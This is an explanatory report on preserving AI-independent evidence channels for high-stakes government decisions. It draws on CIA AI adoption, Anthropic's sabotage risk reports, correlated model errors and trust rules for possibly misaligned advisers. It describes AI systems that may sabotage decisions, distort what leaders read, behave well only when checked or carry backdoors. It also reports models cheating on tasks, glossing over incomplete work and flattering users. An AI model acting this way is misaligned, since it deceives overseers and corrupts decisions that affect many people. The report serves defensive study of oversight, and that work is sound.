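# Preserving AI-Independent Evidence Channels for High-Stakes Government and Corporate Decisions

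## How AI comes to stand between decision-makers and the facts

An AI-independent evidence channel is a way for the head of a government or company to learn a fact without having to trust an AI system. It might be an officer who meets an informant in person, or a paper ledger in a locked room. Presidents and chief executives seldom see raw records; their staff have always read the files and written the memo. AI systems now do a growing share of that reading and writing. Most are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and produce text of their own. If such a system gets something wrong, or somebody tampers with it, a leader without an independent channel may have no way to notice.

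An evidence channel is the whole route by which information about an event reaches a decision-maker. Someone observes the event and records it. The record travels to the organisation, where someone selects it from many others, summarises it and presents the result. A channel is AI-mediated if an AI system performs at least one of these steps in a way that could change what the decision-maker learns. A program that ranks reports by importance meets this definition, but a spell-checker normally doesn't. A channel is AI-independent if no AI error or manipulation can change the content without leaving a trace that people can find. Selection probably deserves the most suspicion, because a bad observation corrupts one fact, whereas a bad selection can hide a fact that somebody observed and recorded correctly, without making the report look incomplete.

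### An intelligence agency and an AI company

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects and analyses foreign intelligence for the US president and other senior officials. On April 9, 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human took part in the writing. Ellis expects all of the agency's analytic platforms to have "AI co-workers" within two years, which would help analysts draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends. The agency also tested 300 AI projects over the past year, including data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

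AI can handle many of the steps in an evidence channel. Human spies and their technical tools still gather the information, but AI translates or processes the record, picks out trends and drafts the assessment. In the one fully automated report, it also wrote the finished product. Verification deserves particular attention because if the same assistant drafts a finding and then verifies it, the analyst doesn't get an independent check.

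According to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, a religious-affairs intelligence unit in China shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. If, for example, the office had twenty people and finished 2,000 cases a month, each case would get about an hour and a half of staff time. In another Chinese case that TNW describes, the AI model Claude did the selecting, scoring social media posts by political sensitivity and flagging people for the operators. Both accounts come from Claude's American developer, Anthropic, which sees only the use that passes through its own systems.

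Anthropic is probably the best-documented company case. Its managers have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to use and sell, and much of what they know about it comes from older models. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, describes this process for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier Claude models put the new one through simulated scenarios and scored its behaviour. An automated monitor reads most staff sessions with the company's coding tool, and people audit a small subset. Claude Opus 4.5 also read the code of the new model's training environments and scored each out of 100 for how much it might reward power-seeking, and none scored above 18. Anthropic trusts these evaluators mainly because people spent dozens of hours reviewing their output.

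METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, examined this evidence in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It learned that the environment scan had failed to run on 4% of environments, which staff then checked by hand. It recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for such reviews, ideally with human checks as well. METR also had doubts about a staff survey, which was Anthropic's main ground for thinking that the model could not soon replace an entry-level researcher. None of the 16 people surveyed said that it could, but five of them had first answered that it was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after a follow-up that METR suspected might have pressured them.

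### Routing, drafting and the verification gap

Ellis gave assurances that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" and that humans will go on making the important decisions. These assurances reasonably address the worry that a machine will decide, but they do less to address concerns about what the human decision-makers have read.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) develops that worry from the history of imperial China. Emperors held the right to decide, which Niu calls *auctoritas*, but they could not read every memorial from every province, so the practical capacity to govern (*potestas*) drifted towards whoever processed the paperwork. The verification gap is the difference between what a ruler hears and what he can check with reasonable effort. When approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it, a busy, sensible ruler keeps approving drafts,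 and practical control can shift without anyone seizing it.

Niu takes one mechanism from each of three dynasties. Under the Qin, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and prosecuted the officials who called it a deer. After that, nobody corrected him. The Tang court sent military orders through palace eunuchs because the civil service was too slow. The eunuchs began as messengers but came to decide which memorials reached the emperor first, and therefore which problems counted as urgent. Niu calls this routing capture. The Ming mechanism is drafting, in which whoever writes the first version sets a default that the ruler must act to change. In an AI system, retrieval and ranking do the routing, and the drafting interface sets the default.

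The Qin parallel is looser. Niu compares Zhao Gao to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model is pushed towards those that earn high ratings. Raters like agreement, so the model learns to agree. But Zhao Gao, unlike a reward signal, had a plan. The emperor could also see the animal himself, whereas most readers of a summary can't see what it describes.

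Niu adds a statistical test on a small panel of countries from 2016 to 2024. After controlling for the growth of their AI sectors, states with more administrative capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu reads this as consistent with officials absorbing failures out of public sight. It is equally consistent with capable states having fewer failures, or with journalists hearing about fewer of them for some unrelated reason, and a count of public incidents is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Niu calls the test a plausibility probe and does not claim that it measures safety, which seems right, since it is weak evidence. The three dynasties can't show how often mediation goes wrong, because Niu chose them for how cleanly they separate the mechanisms.

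The paper's practical proposals are more convincing. Niu wants organisations to log and audit what evidence a system showed, what it omitted, which options the interface offered, and what happened when a user dissented or asked for verification. The record of omissions matters most, because an auditor could pull twenty excluded documents at random and judge whether a competent person would have excluded them. This only works if something other than the AI keeps the log.

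### Four ways such a channel misleads

The verification gap makes it hard to notice that a channel has gone wrong, whatever the cause. Different causes call for different checks.

When AI gives decision-makers a wrong picture of the facts, the usual cause is honest error. Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as highly capable but not fully reliable on tasks that take a specialist hours. Missing data makes errors more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes slightly more hallucination (invented facts) in a Claude variant that the company had trained to refuse fewer requests, mostly where tools or data were missing or broken. Intelligence analysts usually work with incomplete data. METR also noticed that Opus 4.6 often explained away incomplete work with phrases such as "directionally correct". A minister who reads such a summary may be reassured without learning what was left out. Spot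 checks against the original sources will catch many of these errors, because they aren't deliberately concealed.

A bias that many systems share is harder to catch, because comparing one AI with another may not reveal it. Niu gives the example of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that language models systematically agree with views their users state, even when those views are wrong. If a minister asks for evidence that a neighbouring country is mobilising, assistants from three companies may each find some because of how the question was worded, so their agreement would be weak evidence of mobilisation.

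An outsider can manipulate an AI by altering the model or by feeding it misleading information. An adversary might alter it by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour in chosen circumstances. Anthropic has seen no successful attack of this kind and thinks one unlikely to succeed, but concedes that it sees too little of government use to be confident that its tests would catch one. Feeding the model misleading information requires no access to the ministry that uses it, since anyone who knows which websites the ministry's assistant reads can write pages aimed at it. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an outsider's walk through Anthropic's argument, the company's August 2026 report rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, partly because few actors would have a motive to engineer a catastrophe. That reason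 is weaker for a foreign intelligence service that only wants to mislead a cabinet about a particular border.

Finally, the AI itself might distort the picture on purpose. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. If it also controls what leaders read, it resembles a disloyal official who works in every department. Spot checks help less here, since a capable system might behave well whenever it can tell that someone is checking.

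### Decision sabotage within major governments

Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* lists "decision sabotage within major governments" among the pathways to catastrophe. In the February 2026 reports, the term means that a model uses an opportunity to shape the information and ideas reaching important decision-makers to steer government action towards more power for itself or some other interest of its own. Anthropic believes that governments account for a large majority of the sabotage risk outside frontier AI companies' own use of AI.

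Anthropic reasons that to do this, a model would have to choose what to show and what to leave out across many conversations with leaders and their advisers, without becoming obvious. A model that misbehaves only now and then could not keep that up. It would need consistent hidden goals, and Anthropic's tests found no sign of any, which the company counts as a strong mitigating factor. It gives moderate weight to governments' caution in adopting new technology, and little weight to monitoring, because it sees far less of what happens on customers' systems than on its own. It put the combined risk from all eight of its sabotage pathways at "very low but not negligible".

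The frequency argument is plausible for a slow drift in policy, but less so for a crisis, when a leader may act within hours on a single summary. There is also little evidence about government settings in particular, and Anthropic refers to "a few very lightweight assessments". It did test Claude Gov, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it adapted to refuse less in classified work. That model cooperated significantly more often with requests that would normally count as misuse, but showed little or no change on measures of deception and sabotage, and Anthropic saw no specific cause for concern.

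METR agreed with the overall rating and "mostly" agreed on the government pathway, but flagged a significant issue with the reasoning there. The argument relies on the alignment assessment, the set of tests for hidden goals, which METR did not think sensitive enough. Models can probably recognise many of the scenarios as artificial and behave accordingly. METR had also seen misbehaviour that the assessment missed. On one internal set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. This does not show a plot against a government, but it suggests that the assessment may have missed other behaviours too. METR added that it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use without a major incident. That record is somewhat reassuring about the model in general, but much less so about its use on classified networks, where the public would not hear of an incident.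 METR saw the unredacted report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, but Anthropic kept a right to veto publication, a limit that bears on outside inspection of AI companies generally.

Later reports raised the rating. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, rates the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It leaves out the government pathway because only a few outside customers had access to that model. The August report included the pathway again and raised the rating to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

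The August case rests mainly on the claim that current models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning they can't secretly get around Anthropic's oversight. If that is true, the absence of observed plots is good evidence that there are none. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice a plot (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). In one evaluation, its models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

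*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises another Anthropic argument, that use outside the company is less risky because it is smaller in volume and more conservative. The Chinese office's thousands of monthly investigations fit poorly with this argument. So does the evidence that governments didn't wait for the best model before using AI for surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that every surveillance case Anthropic had found involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved its most powerful ones. Still, these cases concern surveillance offices rather than cabinets, and they don't show that an AI shaped a major decision.

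A "low" rating also concerns catastrophe, a much narrower risk than that of an AI summary misleading a minister. Anthropic gives priority to cases where a model's actions could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by roughly half or more. The February threat model mentioned innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April one excludes "honest mistakes", and so does the August one, according to thezvi. An AI error that led a government into a bad trade deal, or even a small war, could leave the rating unchanged.

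The February rating also came with the condition that no "major world government relies heavily on a Claude model" in a way that would let the model heavily influence high-stakes decisions. Credible evidence that any language model plays this role in a major government that uses Claude would call the assessment into doubt. One automated CIA report doesn't show that degree of reliance. But Ellis's timetable would put AI assistants in every CIA analytic platform by about April 2028, and someone will have to judge during the rollout whether the condition still holds. Anthropic is poorly placed to do this alone because it has a limited view of government use.

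## What makes a second channel independent, and what a weak one is worth

A ministry that doubts its AI's account of events needs to compare it with a second account that is likely to be right when the AI is wrong. A report may not meet this condition even if it comes from a person or was written without AI.

### Human-run, unassisted and AI-independent

A channel is human-run if people make the observations and decide what to pass on. It is unassisted if no person or system in it uses an AI tool. AI-independence depends only on whether people could find out what an AI had changed. A channel can have any one of these properties without the other two.

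Suppose a diplomat interviews a foreign official, has an AI condense her notes, and then shreds the originals. The channel is human-run, but if the AI dropped a sentence about troop movements, nobody could find out. Keeping the notes would solve most of the problem. A press attaché who reads foreign newspapers and types up her own digest uses no AI, so her channel is both human-run and unassisted. It still isn't AI-independent, because a language model may have written some of the articles, and she can't tell which.

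A tide gauge that writes the water level to a file every minute is unassisted, even though no person runs it. It isn't AI-independent if an AI agent maintains the server and can overwrite the file. A border camera that stores its pictures on write-once discs in a locked room is AI-independent, even if nobody watches the border and an AI counts the lorries in copies of the pictures. This is because clerks can recount from the discs. Election researchers call a voting system software-independent for much the same reason. The discs only expose the AI's errors if clerks check them. If they recount 50 random pictures, they have a 92% chance of catching an AI that gets one picture in 20 wrong, but only a 22% chance if it gets one in 200 wrong.

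### Common causes

Two channels that look separate on an organisation chart can still share an input, tool, supplier, transmission route or incentive. A shared element that can make both channels wrong together is called a common cause. Common causes produce correlated errors, meaning that the channels err on the same cases more often than they would by chance. An organisation can look for common causes by tracing each channel step by step from the decision-maker back to the event.

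Two channels can make the same error if they share inputs, tools or an underlying model. If an adversary plants false web pages for a ministry's AI to read, a human researcher who searches the web for confirmation may well find the same pages. Shared tools are easier to overlook. Two analysts who have never met could both misread an intercepted letter because the same program translated it for them. Competing suppliers may also sell products that run on the same underlying model, despite their different brand names. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two models.

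Sources that are otherwise independent can lose that independence if they share a transmission route. An agent's handwritten report and an AI summary may have nothing in common until both arrive in an inbox that an AI sorts. Shared incentives are probably the hardest problem to fix, because no technical separation removes them. Zhao Gao's courtiers could all see that the animal was a deer, but they had reason to call it a horse. A junior officer who wants a promotion and an AI whose training rewarded approval may both tell a minister what he hopes to hear.

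Tracing the route only finds the causes of shared error that somebody thinks of, so it makes sense to also count how often both channels were wrong in past cases with known answers. If an AI errs in 5% of cases and a human channel in 20%, independent errors would coincide in 1% of cases. A much higher rate suggests that the channels share a cause of error.

The method works only when there are enough errors to count. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. A ministry worried about surprise attacks has a similar problem, because it has very few past ones to score. An adversary can also pick the one case where both channels are weak, and an average over past cases won't reveal that shared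 weakness.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose that, based on experience, there is a 0.2 probability that a neighbouring country is mobilising its army. The AI says "yes" with probability 0.95 if the country is mobilising and 0.05 if it is not. In 1,000 such situations, the country would be mobilising in 200, and the AI would say "yes" in 190 of them. It would also say "yes" in 40 of the other 800. A "yes" therefore raises the probability of mobilisation to 190/230, or 0.83.

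Suppose we add a human channel that reports "yes" with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, and whose errors are independent of the AI's. It agrees with the AI's "yes" in 152 of the 190 true cases and 8 of the 40 false ones, so agreement raises the probability that the claim is true to 152/160, or 0.95. Even this mediocre source is worth having, because it contradicts 32 of the AI's 40 false alarms.

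The same calculation is quicker in odds. Each independent source multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of its answer if the claim is true divided by the chance if it is false:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 0.25 \times 19 \times 4 = 19$$

Odds of 19 to 1 are a probability of 0.95.

Suppose instead that half the time the human channel just repeats the AI, and the minister can't tell when. Perhaps the officer sometimes reads the AI's summary before he makes his calls. He then backs the AI's "yes" with probability 0.9 if the claim is true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 0.6 if it is false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). The last factor falls from 4 to 1.5, so when the two channels agree, the probability that the claim is true is only 0.88.

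A "no" from him still lowers the probability to 0.54, because he never disagrees while he is copying. But he disagrees half as often, and now contradicts only 16 of the 40 false alarms.

The copying also makes the officer look better at his job, because the AI is more accurate than he is. It raises his accuracy from 80% to 87.5%. A ministry that promotes people for accuracy alone will therefore encourage copying and pay for a check it isn't getting. It could detect the copying by counting the cases that he and the AI both got wrong. Over 200 past cases there would be about six, whereas their separate error rates predict about one if their errors were independent.

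In the worst case, the AI outputs "yes" regardless of the truth. Its answer then carries no information, so the human channel's "yes" is the only evidence.

| How the channels behave | Probability if both say "yes" | Probability if only the AI says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Human channel independent of the AI | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Human channel copies the AI half the time | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Human channel always copies the AI | 0.83 | never happens |
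| AI always says "yes", human channel independent | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| AI always says "yes", human channel copies half the time | 0.27 | 0.06 |

A minister who doesn't know his AI has broken in this way will keep reading the top row. He will believe the odds of mobilisation are 19 to 1 when they are even. If the answer from the human channel is "no", he will think the question is roughly open when the claim is almost certainly false.

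### Whether another AI can do the checking

A second AI model would be a much cheaper check than an officer with a telephone, but it would work well only if different models make different mistakes. Decades ago, engineers faced the same question about whether different ordinary computer programs make different mistakes.

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task, and the system takes the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, three decent programs can be far more reliable than any one of them. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random ones alongside a reference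 program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independence would predict about 126, based on the test statistic. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

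Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original claim covered only one small program and left open that voting might still help. The programmers were people, and two human teams can share errors too, particularly on the parts of a problem that everybody finds hard.

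Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the entry tests. Over a million random cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times, against the 115 expected if failures were independent. They traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Taking a majority vote of three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131. A second or third AI is therefore useful, but anyone who assumes independence will overestimate how much it helps.

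The broadest evidence on language models that answer questions comes from Kim and colleagues, who measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors 13.5 percentage points more often. A buyer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less independence than expected.

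Random choice is a low bar, however, since people who write exams try to make the wrong answers tempting. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Their measure, CAPA, is

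$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means that the models are no more alike than that. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

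Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be 71% correct and a more capable Llama model 67% correct. An AI that reviews another AI's intelligence report will probably tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself. The data can't show that similarity causes the favouritism, and the researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

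Those models are old by now, but newer ones don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

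$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Kohli (2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and found they were worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, but the comparison favours them because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people.

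Mistakes in the answer keys are one reason to discount these figures. When the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is counted as sharing an error, which inflates the correlation most for models that are seldom wrong. Hossain and colleagues saw little change when they randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels, but they did this with their weaker judges. In a test of rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) flagged 5.5% of the key as suspect, and removing those questions made little difference. Bad keys probably account for some of the correlation, but not most of it.

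The correlation also varies a lot by task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the error patterns of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while most of the other models correlated at about 0.90. On 568 forecasting questions, however, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between Claude's errors and Gemini's, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. A ministry therefore can't rely on published figures to tell whether two brands are independent, and has to measure the correlation between their errors on its own kind of question.

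Suppose the minister in the mobilisation example consults a second AI that is as accurate as the first. If their errors were independent, a second "yes" would raise the probability from 0.83 to 0.99. If their errors correlate at 0.56, both models say "yes" to a false claim in 2.9% of cases instead of 0.25%, and the probability rises only to 0.89. The human channel errs four times as often as the second AI, yet its agreement would raise the probability further, to 0.95.

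Mixing different kinds of models can make a panel of AI checkers more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the number of effective judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone on one dataset, though more accurate on another. Changing the form of the task also helps a little. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compared pairs of wrong formal specifications that models had written for programs. The two matched 25% of the time if both were in the same formal language and 22% if they were in different ones. On a set of problems where wrong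 answers were harder to match, the rate fell from 10% to 6%.

More votes are not a substitute for any of this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but someone still has to know which model to believe.

### Advice from an AI that may be misaligned

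All of these measurements treat the AI's errors as accidents. A misaligned AI might choose its reports to do damage, and even a small chance of this matters. If there is a 10% chance that the minister's AI says "yes" whatever the truth, the probability that the true answer is yes when the AI says so is 0.62 instead of 0.83. An independent "yes" from the human channel raises that probability to 0.87.

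Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, work out in general how to use such an adviser. A user has to choose an action without knowing the true state of the world. She has some information of her own, and the AI has other information, which it reports as a probability. With a known probability *α*, the AI is aligned and reports truthfully. Otherwise it can report anything, and she assumes that it will pick whatever hurts her most. She scores each possible decision rule as

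$$\alpha \times (\text{payoff if the AI is truthful}) + (1-\alpha) \times (\text{payoff if it does its worst})$$

and chooses the rule with the highest score. They also assume that, once the true state is fixed, her information and the AI's are statistically independent.

Their main result is that the best rule always amounts to a trust region, a set of reports that she takes at face value. If a report falls outside it, she acts as if the AI had reported the nearest value inside, meaning the one that would do her the least harm if the original report were true. She then combines that value with her own information by Bayes' rule. The rule limits the influence of extreme reports because a misaligned AI would send them if they could sway her strongly.

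For a true-or-false question, the trust region is a range around the user's prior probability. If *α* is one half or less, the range shrinks to the prior and she should ignore the AI, because a misaligned AI can lie often enough to cancel out the information in the truthful reports. Above one half, the range widens as *α* rises. The equations are easy to solve when the prior is 0.5, truthful reports are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the user has no information of her own, and her loss grows with the square of her error. The range then runs from 0.36 to 0.64 if *α* is 0.75, from 0.24 to 0.76 if it is 0.9, and from 0.08 to 0.92 if it is 0.99. So in this case, a user who is 90% sure that her AI is honest should treat a report of 97% as if it were 76%. This seems surprisingly strict compared with how people use AI today, but it follows from assuming the worst about the remaining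 10%.

When there are many possible states, the AI can be worth consulting at a much lower *α*, sometimes barely above one divided by the number of states. When the user has only two possible actions and no information of her own, she should generally either follow the AI completely or ignore it. For example, if, on truthful reports, the expected gains from acting are three times the expected losses, she should follow the AI only when *α* exceeds 0.75, and otherwise do what she would have done without it.

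A user who has her own information should give it full weight, since distorting it never helps her. She should also keep it from the AI, because a misaligned adviser could use it to tailor its lies. Her information matters more once she caps how far the AI can move her. Suppose the minister's trust region for the mobilisation question ends at 0.6, so he treats the AI's 0.83 as 0.6. An independent human channel then moves him to 0.86 if the answer is "yes" or 0.27 if it is "no". Without the cap, a "no" would have left him at 0.54.

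Dworczak and Smolin suggest that organisations write such rules down in advance, instead of deciding case by case how far to trust the AI. In radiology, for example, a near-certain cancer score would count as strong evidence, but a doctor would need follow-up tests or other corroboration to treat it as conclusive.

The main practical difficulty is that nobody knows *α*. Nobody can derive it from Anthropic's catastrophe ratings, and an AI that is honest on routine questions might not be honest about a war. Assuming the worst may also be too pessimistic, since most misaligned systems would presumably have some aim other than hurting this particular user. The rule also depends on the channels being independent, which the user has more control over. If the minister's officer has read the AI's summary before making his calls, his "yes" may only repeat the AI's, and it will push the minister past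 the cap that was supposed to protect him.

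## Human-run collection: agents, interviews, surveys and site visits

The human channel in the mobilisation example was valuable because its errors didn't coincide with the AI's. To get the same benefit, an organisation needs people who learn things by talking to others or by going to look, and it has to know which parts of their work involved AI.

### One report, from question to delivery

Suppose the minister sends an officer to find out whether the neighbouring army is moving troops by rail. The officer knows a freight dispatcher in a border town.

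A person should write the officer's list of questions before seeing the AI's assessment. If an AI that has already processed the satellite pictures writes the list, the officer will look where the AI was looking and inherit its blind spots. The officer also needs some general background. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer (an officer who recruits and handles foreign agents), points out in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that officers with no briefing on a technical subject won't recognise valuable information, and so won't report it.

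AI can also take part in conversations with a source. *The Digital Case Officer*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, imagines a case officer's work in 2028. An AI system picks out a frustrated foreign researcher from his posts and travel data. It chats with him for a week on a message board under a false identity, and the officer takes over once he seems willing to talk. When she meets him in person, a wearable device shows her prompts about his behaviour. The AI then drafts the report of the meeting, which she revises and approves. She authorises each step, but the AI chooses whom she meets, shapes what he expects and writes the first account of what he tells her. SCSP recommends this kind of partnership, with an audit trail and a human making the critical decisions.

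The officer who visits the dispatcher would have to leave such a device at home. If he doesn't speak the language well, he needs a human interpreter, or at least a recording that a second translator can check, because a translation program could change the report's meaning by turning "postponed" into "cancelled". He should write his notes by hand straight after the conversation, before opening any tool that might reword them. In a hostile country, notes can get a source arrested, so he may have to wait until he reaches the embassy, when he will remember less.

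The officer then writes the report himself. According to three intelligence veterans writing in The Cipher Brief, after every meeting the officer usually records what the source said and adds his own view of its reliability, including what other evidence supports and what he has only assumed. An AI drafting from his notes could easily blur these distinctions. If the dispatcher saw forty flatcars and heard from a cousin that they were for tanks, the minister might read that forty flatcars are carrying tanks.

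Finally, the report has to reach the minister. An AI that condenses the day's reports into one briefing can leave out the dispatcher. The minister can't read every report, but he can read a few, picked at random by an aide, in the collectors' own words, and he can question the officer in person about the few matters that worry him most.

Keeping AI out of every step is slow, and a ministry will probably manage it for only a few questions. For the rest, it can let AI translate and draft if it keeps the original notes and recordings for spot checks.

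### Whether AI makes human sources more valuable

Mulligan argues that AI will make human sources more important. He supports this claim more with reasoning than with data. His article, published in March 2026 in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, is mainly about what intelligence services should do and presents his own views rather than the CIA's.

Mulligan starts with the falling price of technical collection. Satellite imagery was once available only to states with a space programme, but anyone can now order commercial pictures with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. If AI makes other kinds of technical collection cheap too, they will give no state much of an advantage. The advantage will then come from what only people can reach, such as leaders' intentions or files on air-gapped computers. He compares this to betting on horses. In the 1980s, gamblers with statistical models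 beat experienced horseplayers, but every serious bettor now has the models, so instinct and judgement increasingly make the difference again.

This argument seems right about competition between states. It matters less to a minister who wants to check his own AI, since a satellite picture is just as accurate when his rivals can buy it too. The argument is useful to him mainly because it points out that an agent close to the leadership can report what the leaders intend to do, which a camera can't show.

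Mulligan's argument about disinformation bears more directly on checking. He imagines a country that generates ten fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value, all indistinguishable from it. An intercepted call then has a 1 in 11 chance of being real. A human agent might know which calls took place but not what was said, so the agent and the intercepts together could reveal the content of the real calls. How much this helps depends on how accurate the agent is. If the agent is guessing, the chance that a call he vouches for is real stays at 9%. It rises to only 29% if he is right 80% of the time, like the human channel in the mobilisation example, and to 66% if he is right 95% of the time.

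Mulligan himself warns that agents may already be using AI to fabricate intelligence. An agent can give a language model the names and structure of his ministry, his colleagues' work and his own past reports, and get plausible new reports to sell. If he fears surveillance, he can run the model on his own computer. Convincing fake photographs and documents used to require an intelligence service, but anyone can now make them. An official with an impressive title but no real access can keep up a false story much longer than before.

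These warnings weaken the disinformation argument but don't refute it. An officer can test an agent's reports for years against events the agent could not have guessed, which isn't possible with an anonymous recording. But a new agent hasn't been tested this way, so his reports should count for much less than they would have before AI.

Deepfakes make it hard to know who sent an electronic message, and AI may also help attackers get around encryption. Older methods of passing material avoid both problems. In a dead drop, the agent leaves material at a hidden place for the officer to collect, and in a brush pass, one hands it to the other as they walk past each other. Mulligan notes that a well-executed dead drop gives the officer confidence that the material comes from his agent. The agent could still be lying or mistaken, however, or could have used a language model to write a false report.

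Surveillance is probably the bigger threat to these methods. Security services can use AI to search huge amounts of camera footage, recognise faces and flag a possible brush pass as it happens. Small drones could follow every suspected officer around the clock. Mulligan thinks this has limits, because if an officer drops a paper cup with a memory card hidden inside, no system can easily distinguish him from all the people who litter. But a security service can pick up every cup that a *suspected* officer drops. The old methods will therefore work mainly for officers whose cover holds, and Mulligan thinks a leak of officers' names, once manageable, could now be catastrophic.

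Mulligan describes his arguments as largely independent, so that if one is wrong, the others may still hold. But all three need an officer who can reach an agent without exposing him, so surveillance could undermine them all at once. Mulligan accepts that the supply of human intelligence may shrink even as each remaining report gains value. This makes sense as economics, but a ministry whose last agent in a country has been imprisoned has no agent reports from there to compare with its AI's output.

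Some of his recommendations would also put AI back into the human channel. He suggests that an AI could handle the first contact with walk-ins, who turn up offering information, because most of them are deranged, fabricating or working for the other side. If the AI turned away a genuine source, nobody would find out unless a person reviewed some of the rejections. He also cites a system that detected liars with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects worse results in the field. Even with 98% accuracy on both lies and true statements, half of the statements it flagged as lies would be true if one statement in 50 were a lie. A ministry that believes its agents only when an AI system rates them as truthful also no longer has an independent check on AI.

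### Surveys and the people who answer them

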